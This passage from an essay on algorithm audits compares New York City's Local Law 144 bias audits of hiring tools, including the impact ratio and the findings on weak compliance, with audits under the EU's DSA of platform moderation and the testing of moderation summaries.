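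Most of these errors seem to occur because, in large companies, one team writes the description of the moderation system and another runs it. The description can then stop matching the system without anyone noticing, which is also the most likely way for a behavioral summary to go wrong. These errors don't show that platforms usually lie about their moderation.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has required a much simpler kind of algorithm audit since 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers software that screens or ranks people for jobs. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

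*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. Some of the other employers may have broken the law and some may have used no tool it covers, but outsiders can't tell which. The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

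The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

Very large platforms can't opt out of audits under the DSA the way employers can, because the Commission designates them by name. Nearly all of them have published their audits, although KPMG found none from Temu or XNXX by December 2025. But platforms do make similar choices within the audit. Tavla makes the initial decision about whether a new model is important enough for a new risk assessment, and it proposes the benchmarks for its own compliance. If it could also decide which of its moderators needed a summary, it would have a strong incentive to leave out the worst one.

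The Comptroller's review carries over more directly, because it supports having the Commission repeat a few of an auditor's tests.

The impact ratio itself is harder to transfer to tests of summaries. Every auditor in New York has to calculate it the same way, so results can be compared across audits, unlike those of DSA audits. But the calculation needs only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. Testing a summary also requires a prediction for every post, and two careful readers of line 2 may predict different decisions.
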